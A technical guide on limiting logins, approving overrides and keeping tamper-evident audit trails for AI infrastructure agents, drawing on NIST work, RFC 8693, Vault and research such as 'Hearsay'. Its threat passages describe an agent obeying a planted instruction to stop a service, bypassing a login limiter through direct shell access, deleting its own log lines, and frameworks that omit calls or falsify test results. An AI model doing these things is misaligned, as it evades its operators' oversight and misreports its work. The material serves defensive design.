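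This breaker covers the retries on one connection. If Ansible runs a job with a wrong password on the 25 directory hosts, the login can still fail once on each. The agent's limiter has to stop login attempts across the whole group after the first rejection.

Stopping this early means one misconfigured host can halt work on 24 healthy ones. If m is at least 2, the limiter could allow one more attempt on a different host after the cooldown. A success would show that the problem was on the first host, and a second rejection would confirm that the password is wrong. With m = 1, an engineer has to make that check.

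### What to tell the model

The limiter should return a typed refusal, a structured message that gives the reason and the time of the next permitted attempt, rather than a bare "access denied".

```
status:    login refused before connecting
reason:    credential_rejected
account:   svc-ops, company directory
affects:   hosts 16 to 40
retry_at:  none until the password changes
reported:  on-call engineer, 14:07
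```

The `affects` line indicates that host 21 will fail for the same reason as host 20. The model can then finish any work that doesn't need svc-ops and report the rest.

*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, gives an example in which the right person learned of a refusal. An airline customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed on a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The system blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a human with a summary that named the rule behind the block.

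A clear message doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, so the framework also has to enforce the cooldown. If the agent can run `ssh` or `sudo` from its shell, it can bypass the limiter. The sandbox should block direct connections to the hosts and the directory, and send every login through the broker. The framework should also refuse any account that the task doesn't name. Otherwise, an agent in a cooldown could switch to the backup account, which has its own count, and start again. The same restriction stops an attacker from using injected instructions to make the agent lock other people's accounts.

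### Urgent repairs and overrides

A cooldown can delay a repair while a service is down. With pam_faillock's defaults and r = 1, the agent waits 15 minutes after one failure, longer than the ten-minute lockout the cooldown is meant to prevent. On a local account that nobody else uses, the team can cut the wait to seven and a half minutes by setting r to 0. The longer wait is easier to justify for svc-ops, because a lockout there also blocks the backup job and several engineers. Margosis adds that the cause of an accidental lockout can take a long time to find.

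The best way to reduce the delay is to give the agent its own directory account. The agent then doesn't have to leave some of the allowed failed logins for others, and if it locks its account, the backup job still runs.

Some cooldowns will still need an override. A limiter that resets only after a successful login but blocks every login would never release the account. *NOMOS* nearly created a similar deadlock when it compiled a shop's rules. One extracted rule would have blocked the customer lookup tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, which required those same tools. The system detected the problem and removed the lookup tools from the rule.

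The on-call engineer is the natural approver for an override, provided they can see the account's status in the directory. They should approve it outside the agent's conversation, because an injected message could claim that someone had already agreed. Each approval should cover one attempt on one account and expire within minutes. An override also uses up part of the reserve. With k = 3 and r = 1, a failed override brings the count to two, and the next mistake by anyone locks the account.

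If the account has already locked, the engineer should find the correct password before allowing another attempt. Microsoft says Entra ID locks an account again if the first login after a lockout fails, and that repeated lockouts last longer. It also advises organisations that use lockouts to have a process for unlocking accounts. At night, the engineer repairing the web service may not have permission to unlock svc-ops, so the alert should also go to someone who does.

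## Recording who did what without recording the secret

When svc-ops locks at night, the directory's log records the account, the time and the host where each login failed, but not which of the people and programs sharing the account sent the old password, or who gave the agent its task. The audit trail has to record both without becoming another place where the password leaks.

### What a record contains

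The framework or the broker should write one record for each action the agent attempts. The model's own summary isn't enough, because it may leave something out.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | Separates one running copy of the agent from others with the same name |
| Model and version | Lets a team rerun the case on the same model, or find everything a faulty version did |
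| Delegated by | Names the person or scheduled job that gave the agent the task |
| Host and account | Leads to the matching line in the host's own log |
| Action | Gives the operation and its harmless parameters |
| Time | Puts records from different machines in order |
| Policy decision | Shows which rule allowed or refused the action, and which version of the rule |
| Result | Separates attempts from completed actions |
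| Task identifier | Groups all the records of one job |
| Credential reference | Shows which credential the agent used, so that a team can revoke it and find its other uses |

The time in a log entry needs a time zone. In Lynch and Panchal's sample logs, a web interface sends a request at 08:21:58, with no zone given. Vault logs the resulting request for a database login at 00:22:01 UTC. The events are three seconds apart, but an investigator could easily read them as eight hours apart.

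Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. These checks would expose an altered agent even if it kept writing the old version number in the log's model field. However, a team that rents its model from an outside provider can't inspect the model and has to record whatever version name the provider returns.

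Suppose the 40-host job starts at 13:57. While the agent is restarting the service on host 19, someone changes the svc-ops password in the directory but forgets to update the secret store. This is the record of the restart on host 19:

```
{
  "record":       "7f3a-000058",
  "time":         "2026-11-18T14:06:04.418Z",
  "agent":        "ops-agent/7f3a",
  "model":        "example-model-2026-10-02",
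  "delegated_by": "person-2207",
  "task":         "task-4821",
  "host":         "host-19",
  "account":      "directory/svc-ops",
  "action":       "service.restart",
  "parameters":   {"service": "web"},
  "policy":       {"decision": "allow", "rule": "restart-web",
                   "version": 12},
  "credential":   {"type": "password",
                   "ref": "hmac-k3:9c41e07ab25d8f36"},
  "result":       {"status": "success", "exit_code": 0,
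                   "seconds": 21.8}
}
```

On host 20, the directory rejects the password, which goes into record 59. The framework fetches the password again, receives the same one, and the limiter refuses to send it:

```
{
  "record":       "7f3a-000060",
  "time":         "2026-11-18T14:06:33.907Z",
  "agent":        "ops-agent/7f3a",
  "model":        "example-model-2026-10-02",
  "delegated_by": "person-2207",
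  "task":         "task-4821",
  "host":         "host-20",
  "account":      "directory/svc-ops",
  "action":       "login",
  "parameters":   {"method": "ssh"},
  "policy":       {"decision": "deny", "rule": "login-limiter",
                   "version": 4, "reason": "credential_rejected"},
  "credential":   {"type": "password",
                   "ref": "hmac-k3:9c41e07ab25d8f36"},
  "result":       {"status": "not_attempted", "retry_at": null}
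}
```

Both records have the same credential reference, so the agent used one password throughout, and the change must have happened in the directory. The status `not_attempted` explains why host 20 has no log line for this login. Without that status, an engineer comparing the two logs might suspect that someone had deleted a line from the host's log.

### How a shared account hides the actor

Suppose someone deletes a cache directory on host 20 at 14:10. The host's log shows three open svc-ops sessions, one from the agent and two from engineers, all through the same gateway. The login lines differ only in their times and port numbers. Each engineer can plausibly blame the agent, and the agent's records can't disprove this, because they cover only the actions that went through its framework. A thief using the leaked password would add a fourth session that looks like the rest.

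Non-repudiation means that whoever performed an action can't credibly deny it later. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials leaves gaps in accountability, whether people or agents do it. It argues that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

Running the agent under an engineer's personal account can be worse than sharing svc-ops. Log entries under svc-ops are ambiguous about who acted, but entries under the personal account wrongly attribute the agent's actions to the engineer, and an investigator has no reason to doubt them.

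Rotating a shared password doesn't help identify who used it either. Lynch and Panchal note that when Vault periodically changes the password of a fixed database account, several sessions may still use the same password. If Vault instead creates a login for each request, each username in the database's log belongs to a single request.

A separate account for each agent shows which agent acted, but not who was controlling it. Enterprise Security Tech's coverage of government guidance on agents describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

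### Keeping the person and the agent apart

When an engineer asks an agent to restart a service, the agent performs the restart on the engineer's authority, so the record needs both names. OAuth has a standard way to carry them, known as token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 (2020) defines. In the restart job, it would work as follows:

1. The engineer signs in, and the company's login service issues a token that names the engineer.
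2. The agent's framework proves its own identity and receives a token that names the agent.
3. The framework sends both tokens to the login service, the engineer's as the subject token and the agent's as the actor token. It also names the system it wants to reach and the permissions it needs.
4. The login service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer. The engineer's token can list a permitted agent in a claim (a named statement inside a token) called `may_act`.
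5. The login service issues a new token, with the engineer in the `sub` claim and the agent in the `act` claim.
6. The target checks the token's signature and writes both names to its log.

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "person-2207",
  "aud":   "restart-broker",
  "scope": "restart:web",
  "exp":   1795012020,
  "act":   {"sub": "ops-agent/7f3a"}
}
```

Here `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `exp` is its expiry time, 14:27 UTC. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent that checks databases, a further exchange nests the claims:

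```
"act": {"sub": "db-agent/02",
        "act": {"sub": "ops-agent/7f3a"}}
```

The outermost name is the agent acting now. RFC 8693 allows the target to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and this current actor. The names nested further inside are there for information, which makes them useful in an audit trail.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer. The target then can't distinguish the agent from the engineer, even if the login service checked both. Support for token exchange doesn't guarantee an `act` claim, so a team should inspect the tokens its login service actually issues.

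Microsoft's version, which Lynch and Panchal use, puts the agent's application ID in the `azp` (authorized party) claim. All running copies of the agent share that ID, so the framework has to record the instance separately. The Vault login entry they print includes metadata for the user, the tool server and the role, but not the agent. Their configuration lets only one agent application use that role, so an investigator can identify the application from the role if the configuration hasn't changed since the login.

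They also have every component log a correlation ID, an identifier that travels with the request from the web interface to Vault, so that related log lines are easy to find. But a program can put any text in the header that carries the ID, so only the signed token is good evidence of who was behind a request. The sample ID also ends in the user's first name, despite the guide's own advice to keep personal information out of it.

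Even a signed token shows only that the engineer authorised the agent, and perhaps a type of action, not that the engineer wanted this restart. The task identifier should lead to the original request and to the exact wording of any approval question the engineer answered along the way. Such approvals can be weak evidence too. According to NIST's post, people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, which undermines accountability.

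If the agent runs on a schedule, no engineer is signed in to supply a subject token. The record can instead name the scheduled job, and a separate register can name the person who owns that job.

### AWS sessions and SSH certificates

Many systems that an infrastructure agent uses don't accept OAuth tokens directly, so the framework has to copy the names into something the target system logs.

On AWS, a program that takes on a role can supply a session name and a source identity, each up to 64 characters long. For this job, they could be `task-4821` and `person-2207`. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records both with the calls made using the temporary credentials. If the agent uses its role to take on another, it can choose a new session name, but the source identity carries over and nobody can change it during the session.

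AWS records the source identity that the caller supplies without checking that person 2207 asked for anything. The framework should therefore make the request, out of the model's reach, and the role's policy can refuse any caller whose session has no source identity or one that isn't on an approved list.

SSH certificates have a free-text field, the key ID, for the same purpose. A certificate authority, a service whose signature the hosts trust, signs the agent's public key together with the permitted account names, a validity period, a serial number and the key ID. The command might be:

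```
ssh-keygen -s ca_key -I "task-4821 ops-agent/7f3a person-2207" \
    -n svc-ops -V +30m -z 90417 agent_key.pub
```

When the agent logs in, OpenSSH's server writes the key ID and serial number to its log next to the account name. The three sessions on host 20 could then be told apart even though all used svc-ops.

| | Person or job | Agent or task | Credential reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | `sub` | `act` | Token ID, if the token has one |
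| AWS session | Source identity | Session name | Access key ID |
| SSH certificate | Key ID | Key ID | Serial number |

The certificate identifies the login but not the commands that follow. Linux's audit system can link those commands to the login because it gives each login a session number and attaches that number to later events, even after the user switches accounts with `sudo`. An investigator can look up the session number for the cache deletion, find the matching login, and read its key ID.

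### Referring to a credential

Some credentials come with an identifier that can be logged without revealing the secret. AWS access keys have key IDs, certificates have serial numbers, and Vault's database logins have lease IDs. Vault also issues an accessor with each token. An administrator can use the accessor to look up the token's properties or revoke the token, but nobody can log in with the accessor.

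A reference can still be sensitive, because someone who collects accessors from a log and has the right permissions could revoke tokens that other agents need. In the audit entries that Lynch and Panchal print, Vault has replaced the accessor, token, database username and password with keyed hashes but left the lease ID in plain text. An administrator can therefore use the lease ID from the log to end the login without seeing the password.

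Vault's log contains a hash of the username, while the database's log shows it in plain text, so searching Vault's log for the plain username finds nothing. An investigator can instead send the username to Vault's `/sys/audit-hash` endpoint and search Vault's log for the hash it returns. This works only from the database's log to Vault's, since nobody can turn a hash back into a username.

The svc-ops password has no identifier of its own. The framework has to make one, and the obvious way to do it is unsafe.

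### Why a plain hash gives the password away

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. An eight-character password made of lowercase letters and digits has

36⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹²

possible values. At ten billion guesses a second, which a single graphics card can manage for SHA-256, trying them all takes 282 seconds, or less than five minutes.

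The svc-ops password, `Fjord"7/mast`, is longer but hardly better. An attacker might guess that it consists of two common words with a symbol, a digit and another symbol between them. With a list of 20,000 words and 32 symbols, that gives

20,000² × 32² × 10 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹²

possibilities, which take about seven minutes. If the log platform held a plain hash of this password, everyone with an account there could recover it.

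Adding a salt, a random value stored beside the hash, stops attackers from using tables they computed in advance. It doesn't stop an attacker from guessing one particular password, because the attacker can read the salt in the log and include it in every guess. A different salt in each record would also give the same password a different hash each time, so the two records above would no longer match.

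A keyed hash solves both problems. The usual construction, HMAC, mixes a secret key K into the calculation:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

where H is the hash function, m is the text, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. To test a guess, an attacker now needs K as well. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless, while the framework can still give the same password the same fingerprint every time.

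The fingerprint should be computed from the system, account name and password together. Otherwise, two accounts with the same password would have the same fingerprint, and anyone reading the log would learn that a password stolen from one also opens the other.

The references in the two records are cut to 64 bits to keep them short. For n different credentials, the chance that any two share a fingerprint is about n²/2⁶⁵. With a million credentials, that is roughly one in 37 million.

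If K leaks, an attacker who can read the log can again recover the password in minutes, so K belongs in the broker or the secret store and never on the log platform. Access to the calculation matters too, because someone who can call an endpoint like Vault's 100 times a second could try the 10,000 most common passwords in 100 seconds, even though trying every eight-character password in the first example would take about 900 years.

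The team will also need to replace K from time to time, which gives the same password a new fingerprint. The `k3` in the reference identifies the key, so an investigator won't mistake a new key for a new password.

### Recording commands

A restart fits neatly into a record because the broker offers it as a named operation with known parameters. Shell commands are harder. Suppose the agent backs up a database before freeing some disk space:

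```
mysqldump --user=backup -pTarn4moss orders > /tmp/orders.sql
```

The password follows `-p` without a space. A team could record this command in several ways.

| Method | What the record contains | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text | The whole command, with the password masked | Leaks the password if the filter doesn't know this program's options |
| Approved parts | The program, the database name and the exit code | Leaves out the output file, which may now hold a copy of customers' orders |
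| Named operation | `database.export`, the database, the file and a credential reference | Works only for operations that developers have built |

A filter can't treat whatever follows `-p` as a password, because in `ssh -p2222` the option sets a port number. Logging only the approved parts of a command is a safer default for programs the filter doesn't know. Named operations are best where they exist, because the broker supplies the password and it never appears in a command.

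Some teams may want to record a fingerprint of the complete command so that they can later confirm exactly what ran. This fingerprint has to be a keyed hash, because the rest of the record reveals nearly all of the command and leaves only the password unknown. A plain hash of the whole command would therefore be as easy to attack as a plain hash of the password.

Output can also expose secrets, and on a larger scale. For most actions, recording the exit code and the size of the output is enough. When the next step depends on the output, the framework can record the specific value it depends on, such as "service active since 14:06:25".

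### Recording whole sessions

A broker that carries the agent's connection can record everything on the terminal for an investigator to replay later. The recording includes actions nobody thought to define as operations, but also every secret that appears on the screen. Programs such as `sudo` normally don't display a password as the user types it, so recording keystrokes captures the password but recording only the output doesn't.

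| | Session recording | Structured action records |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected commands | Captured | Missed, or reduced to "ran a shell command" |
| Secrets | Likely wherever output contains them | Unlikely if fields hold only approved values |
| Searching for one action | Requires searching text or watching replays | A simple query |
| Size for 40 hosts | About 8 MB | About 70 kB |
| What a script did | Only what it printed | Only what the framework reported |

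The sizes assume that the service check prints 200 kB on each host and that the framework writes three records of about 600 bytes each. Storage is cheap, but watching the whole 20-minute job to find one deleted directory wastes people's time.

Neither method shows what happens inside a script. If the agent runs `./cleanup.sh` and the script prints nothing, the recording shows a file name and an empty line. Linux's audit system can log each program the script starts, but it also logs the arguments, including any passwords.

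Operators should keep a structured record of every action an infrastructure agent takes, and add session recording only when the agent has an unrestricted shell. The recordings belong in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and the action record can include the recording's ID. Staff can then answer everyday questions from the secret-free action records, and anyone who opens a recording knows that it may expose secrets.

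### The reason a model gives

Booth and colleagues ask in their NIST concept paper how agents can log both their actions and their intent. A framework can easily prompt the model to give a reason for restarting a service and save the answer. But that answer is also generated text, and nothing about how a model generates text ensures that the stated reason matches what led to the action.

Suppose the agent reads a planted sentence on host 27 that tells it to stop the web service. It does so and gives the reason "Stopping the service to clear a memory leak". An agent that had really found a memory leak could have written the same words, so the stated reason alone does not show why the agent acted. The reason is still worth logging because one that contradicts the task is a useful warning, but the field needs a label such as `model_stated_reason`, and its text has to go through the redaction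 filter like the model's other messages.

The input the model read before it acted is better evidence. Booth and colleagues list tracking the origin of prompts and input data among their areas of interest. A record could hold the ID of each file, web page or command output that entered the context before the action, without copying the contents. An investigator who found the planted sentence could then rerun the case with and without it, using the same model version in a test environment. If the agent stopped the service in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence very probably influenced the action.

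US agencies now classify an incident partly by where the agent's instructions came from. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that follow a prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. An agent that stops a service on its own initiative and one that obeys a planted sentence may leave identical action records, so classifying the event requires knowing what the agent had read.

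### NIST's project and the draft standards

NIST accepted comments on the concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. One of these, SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), recommends giving each agent a long-lived identity for attribution and separate, short-lived permissions for each task. The record would lead back through every delegation to a responsible person or organisation. SpruceID also recommends that an agent's requests for extra permissions make sense out of context, so that someone can review them later. For the 40 hosts, a request would have to say "restart the web service on host 20" instead of "continue?". SpruceID sells digital credential software and recommends that NIST test such credentials, but separating identity from permissions also works with ordinary tokens.

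Pindrop, a voice security company, describes a "delegation provenance chain" that connects a person's authorisation with the agent's later actions. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked NIST for something similar: durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did.

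In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's principles for building such systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten principles call for both an accountable identity for each agent, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

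NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory. It has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The concept paper proposed focusing first on agents inside a company, which has more control over them and the systems they use, and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources from the initial work. The October principles also cover consumer uses, and NIST plans demonstrations in both settings, according to Biometric Update.

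Some of the missing pieces exist as standards or drafts. NIST's August post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request precise permissions. A token could then specify "restart the web service on host 20" instead of the broad `restart:web`, and copying the token's claims into the audit trail would show what the agent was allowed to do. The post also mentions Transaction Tokens, a draft for passing authorisation details along a chain of people, agents and services, so that permissions can narrow at each step.

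OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces, defines field names for the agent, the model and each tool call, so a team doesn't have to invent its own. Recording a tool's arguments and results is optional because they can contain sensitive data. A team that records them needs to filter them the same way it filters the agent's transcript.

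## Keeping the audit trail complete and unaltered

An agent that has administrator rights to restart services can usually edit the log files on the same host. If it deletes a directory and then deletes the line that recorded the deletion, an investigator who has only that host's log will find nothing wrong. The agent therefore shouldn't be the only author of its audit trail, and it shouldn't be able to change the stored copy.

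Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that only the framework writes. A framework's own records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 records lacked calls that the model had made.

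Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal changes either. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

### Three records of one restart

Only the framework's record contains the task, the person who gave it and the logins that the limiter refused, but it misses anything that runs outside the framework. The broker records every login and operation that passes through it, but not direct connections to a host. The host records each login and, if Linux's audit system is on, each program that runs, but not the task behind them. The agent may be able to edit the host's files, so each host should send its log lines to a collector as it writes them, and the agent should have no account on the collector.

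An investigator can then look for each restart in all three places.

| Framework | Broker | Host | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Someone trimmed the host's log, or the restart never reached the host |
| No | Yes | Yes | The framework left out the restart |
| No | No | Yes | Someone logged in without going through the broker |
| Yes | No | No | The framework recorded a restart that never happened |

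Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison on coding agents. From outside the framework, they logged its traffic with the model as well as the processes and file changes in the sandbox. They then compared this log with the framework's own record to find missing and false items. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exemptions, mostly for the last command output of a run, which the framework never sends back to the model.

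The researchers also had a framework turn a failed test result into a pass before the model saw it. The traffic log contained the same false result, but the process log contained the real exit code and exposed all 11 cases. A host's log could likewise expose a framework that reports a failed restart as a success.

Comparing records doesn't always show who acted, a problem that arises every day with a shared account like svc-ops. In a made-up example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The paper treats the question as open until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, settles it.

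Approvals also need a record from a second system. In the same example, the agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The interface's entry shows only that it registered a confirmation under that user's account. If an engineer approves a login during a cooldown, the service that grants the exception should therefore record the approval.

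### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A hash chain can show whether someone has changed a stored record. Each entry includes a hash of the new record joined to the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ record_i)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy hash makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It joins two numbers, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose each record is the number of a host the agent restarted, and the starting value h₀ is 50. Someone later changes the second record from host 19 to host 27.

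| Entry | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5018 mod 97 = 71 | 18 | 5018 mod 97 = 71 |
| 2 | 19 | 7119 mod 97 = 38 | 27 | 7127 mod 97 = 46 |
| 3 | 20 | 3820 mod 97 = 37 | 20 | 4620 mod 97 = 61 |

A verifier recalculates the hash of entry 2, gets 46 and finds 38 in the log. If the attacker replaces the 38 with 46, entry 3 fails instead, because its hash should now be 61. To hide the change, the attacker has to recalculate every later hash.

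An attacker who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain, since calculating the hashes requires no secret. The rebuilt chain ends in 61 and passes the check. Removing the latest entries is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, notes that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. Its software can mix a secret key into each hash, so that someone who can write to the log can't rebuild the chain without the key.

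Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, which has no successor.

### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

A checkpoint contains the number of entries so far, the latest hash, the time and the recorder's digital signature. The recorder sends it to a place where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change it, such as write-once storage in a separate account. In the example, the checkpoint would contain a count of three entries and the hash 37. The shortened chain has two entries and the rebuilt one ends in 61, so neither matches the checkpoint.

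An attacker can still rewrite entries made after the last checkpoint. At three records per host, the 40-host job produces 120 records in 20 minutes, or one every ten seconds. With a checkpoint every minute, an attacker could rewrite about six records. Bindschaedler and colleagues use batches of 100 events in their main tests. At that batch size, this job would get its first checkpoint after nearly 17 minutes. Slow jobs therefore need checkpoints at fixed intervals, plus one when the task ends. Even then, an attacker who takes over the recorder can write false entries from that moment on.

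Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, so that two organisations in a dispute don't need a trusted third party they agreed on beforehand. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

An outside auditor may need to check one record without seeing the rest of the log, which could name customers or other systems. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The recorder hashes each record, then joins and hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d:

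root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the log includes the third record, the log's keeper supplies the record along with d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes the record to get c, calculates the root from the three hashes and compares it with the root in a signed checkpoint. A proof for one of the job's 120 records needs seven extra hashes, or 224 bytes with SHA-256, while the full log takes about 70 kB.

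These methods protect a record only after the recorder has hashed it, and they can't show that the record was true or that nothing is missing. Dai and colleagues gave a coding framework a hash chain over its own log, then made it leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparing the framework's log with an outside log exposed every omission and invention.

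### When the log can't record an action

If the log platform fails, the broker can refuse the agent's actions (fail closed) or allow them and risk a gap in the record (fail open). Vault fails closed. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, it doesn't respond to a request if none of its enabled audit devices can record it, because ignoring such failures would give attackers an opening.

A second audit device helps if the first one fails outright. But HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that a device that hangs, for example during a network outage, can stop Vault from responding until writes resume. Agents that get their credentials from Vault can then work only until those credentials expire.

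If a network fault takes down the web service on all 40 hosts and also cuts off the log platform, a broker that fails closed prolongs the outage. But a broker that fails open lets anyone who can disrupt the log platform act without a record.

A team can avoid most of this conflict by having the broker write records to its own disk first and forward them later. A gigabyte holds about 1.7 million 600-byte records, enough for more than four and a half hours if 1,000 agents each produce one every ten seconds. The broker should write a record both before and after each action, so that a crash in between still leaves a record of the attempt.

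During the outage, the broker can still allow restarts but refuse deletions and permission changes, which are harder to undo and more useful to an attacker. If it can't write to its own disk either, it should refuse all of the agent's requests, and an engineer can make the repair through an emergency account. The broker's log also needs reserved disk space on a separate machine, so that an agent sent to fix a full disk can still record the repair.

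### Forged lines, missing numbers and wrong clocks

An attacker can add a false entry to a log without having write access to it. Suppose the agent finds an error on host 19, and its framework logs the web address that caused it. A visitor had requested this path, in which `%0A` stands for a line break:

```
/health%0A2026-11-18T14:06:05Z restart host-27 by=person-2207 ok
```

If the framework decodes the path and writes it as plain text, the log contains:

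```
2026-11-18T14:06:04Z error host-19 path=/health
2026-11-18T14:06:05Z restart host-27 by=person-2207 ok
```

The second line looks like a restart that person 2207 requested. Yuan and colleagues warn that such forged entries can mislead anomaly detectors and security monitors. A hash chain doesn't help, because the recorder hashes the false line along with the rest of the text. Writing the record with a proper JSON encoder prevents the forgery by turning the line break into the characters `\n` and keeping the visitor's text inside one field.

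Sequence numbers reveal records that disappear between the recorder and the log platform, as when records 58 and 60 arrive without 59. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission service that runs outside the agent's machine and hashes each entry together with its sequence number, so nobody can renumber the entries without breaking the chain. An action that the framework never recorded leaves no gap in its numbering, so finding that action still requires the broker's or the host's log.

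Comparing logs from different machines also depends on their clocks agreeing. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the permission server records a user's approval of one email at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivers it at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, the email would appear to have gone out a second before the approval. When each clock may be wrong by up to one second, an investigator can't use timestamps to order events that appear less than two seconds apart. All the machines should synchronise their clocks and raise an alert when one drifts. Matching records by a shared task or request identifier is safer than matching them by time.

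### Access, retention and deletion

The agent needs permission to add records through the recorder, but not to read, change or delete them. The people who run the agent shouldn't administer the log, because they may have reasons to hide a mistake. If one administrator account controls the framework, the broker and the log collector, an attacker who steals it can alter all three sets of records to match.

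The three records should also be kept for the same length of time. If the hosts' logs are kept for four weeks and the broker's for a year, they can't be compared for most of that year. In the email example, a storage migration destroys an hour of the permission server's log, so it is impossible to tell whether a user approved one of the emails. Zhao and colleagues treat the loss as a fault in record-keeping, not as proof that the agent broke the rules. Logs need to be kept longer when credentials never expire, since a thief may use a leaked svc-ops password long after the job that leaked it.

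An old log can become harder to search even if it is preserved. HashiCorp warns that once someone disables a Vault audit device, investigators can no longer use Vault to hash a username and search for that hash in the device's log. Re-enabling the device at the same path doesn't help, because Vault then hashes with a new salt.

Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, which is a problem when the law requires a company to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and stores them outside the chain, which contains only their hashes. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted contents, keeps the hashes and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. The hashes should be keyed, for the same reason that a password's fingerprint should be. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead destroy the encryption keys, but they caution that whether this satisfies EU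 data protection law depends on the circumstances.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and also requires them to monitor how it operates. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

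The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because of the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

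Most infrastructure agents probably fall outside these rules. Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in water, gas and electricity supplies. But under the 2026 amendment, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts an online shop's servers would normally be exempt, while one that can shut down a power station's controls might not be.

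Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves much of the logging design open. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

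### Alerts that reach someone in time

Software has to check new log records as they arrive and alert someone who can stop the agent, because a log can't prevent anything if nobody reads it. Four alerts would be useful for the 40-host job.

| Event | What raises the alert |
|---|---|
| Failed login | A rejected svc-ops password in the directory's log with no matching record from the agent's limiter |
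| New target | A login to a host that isn't among the task's 40 |
| Credential used outside its task | A login after the task has ended, or from an address other than the broker's |
| Silence | A missing sequence number or a late checkpoint |

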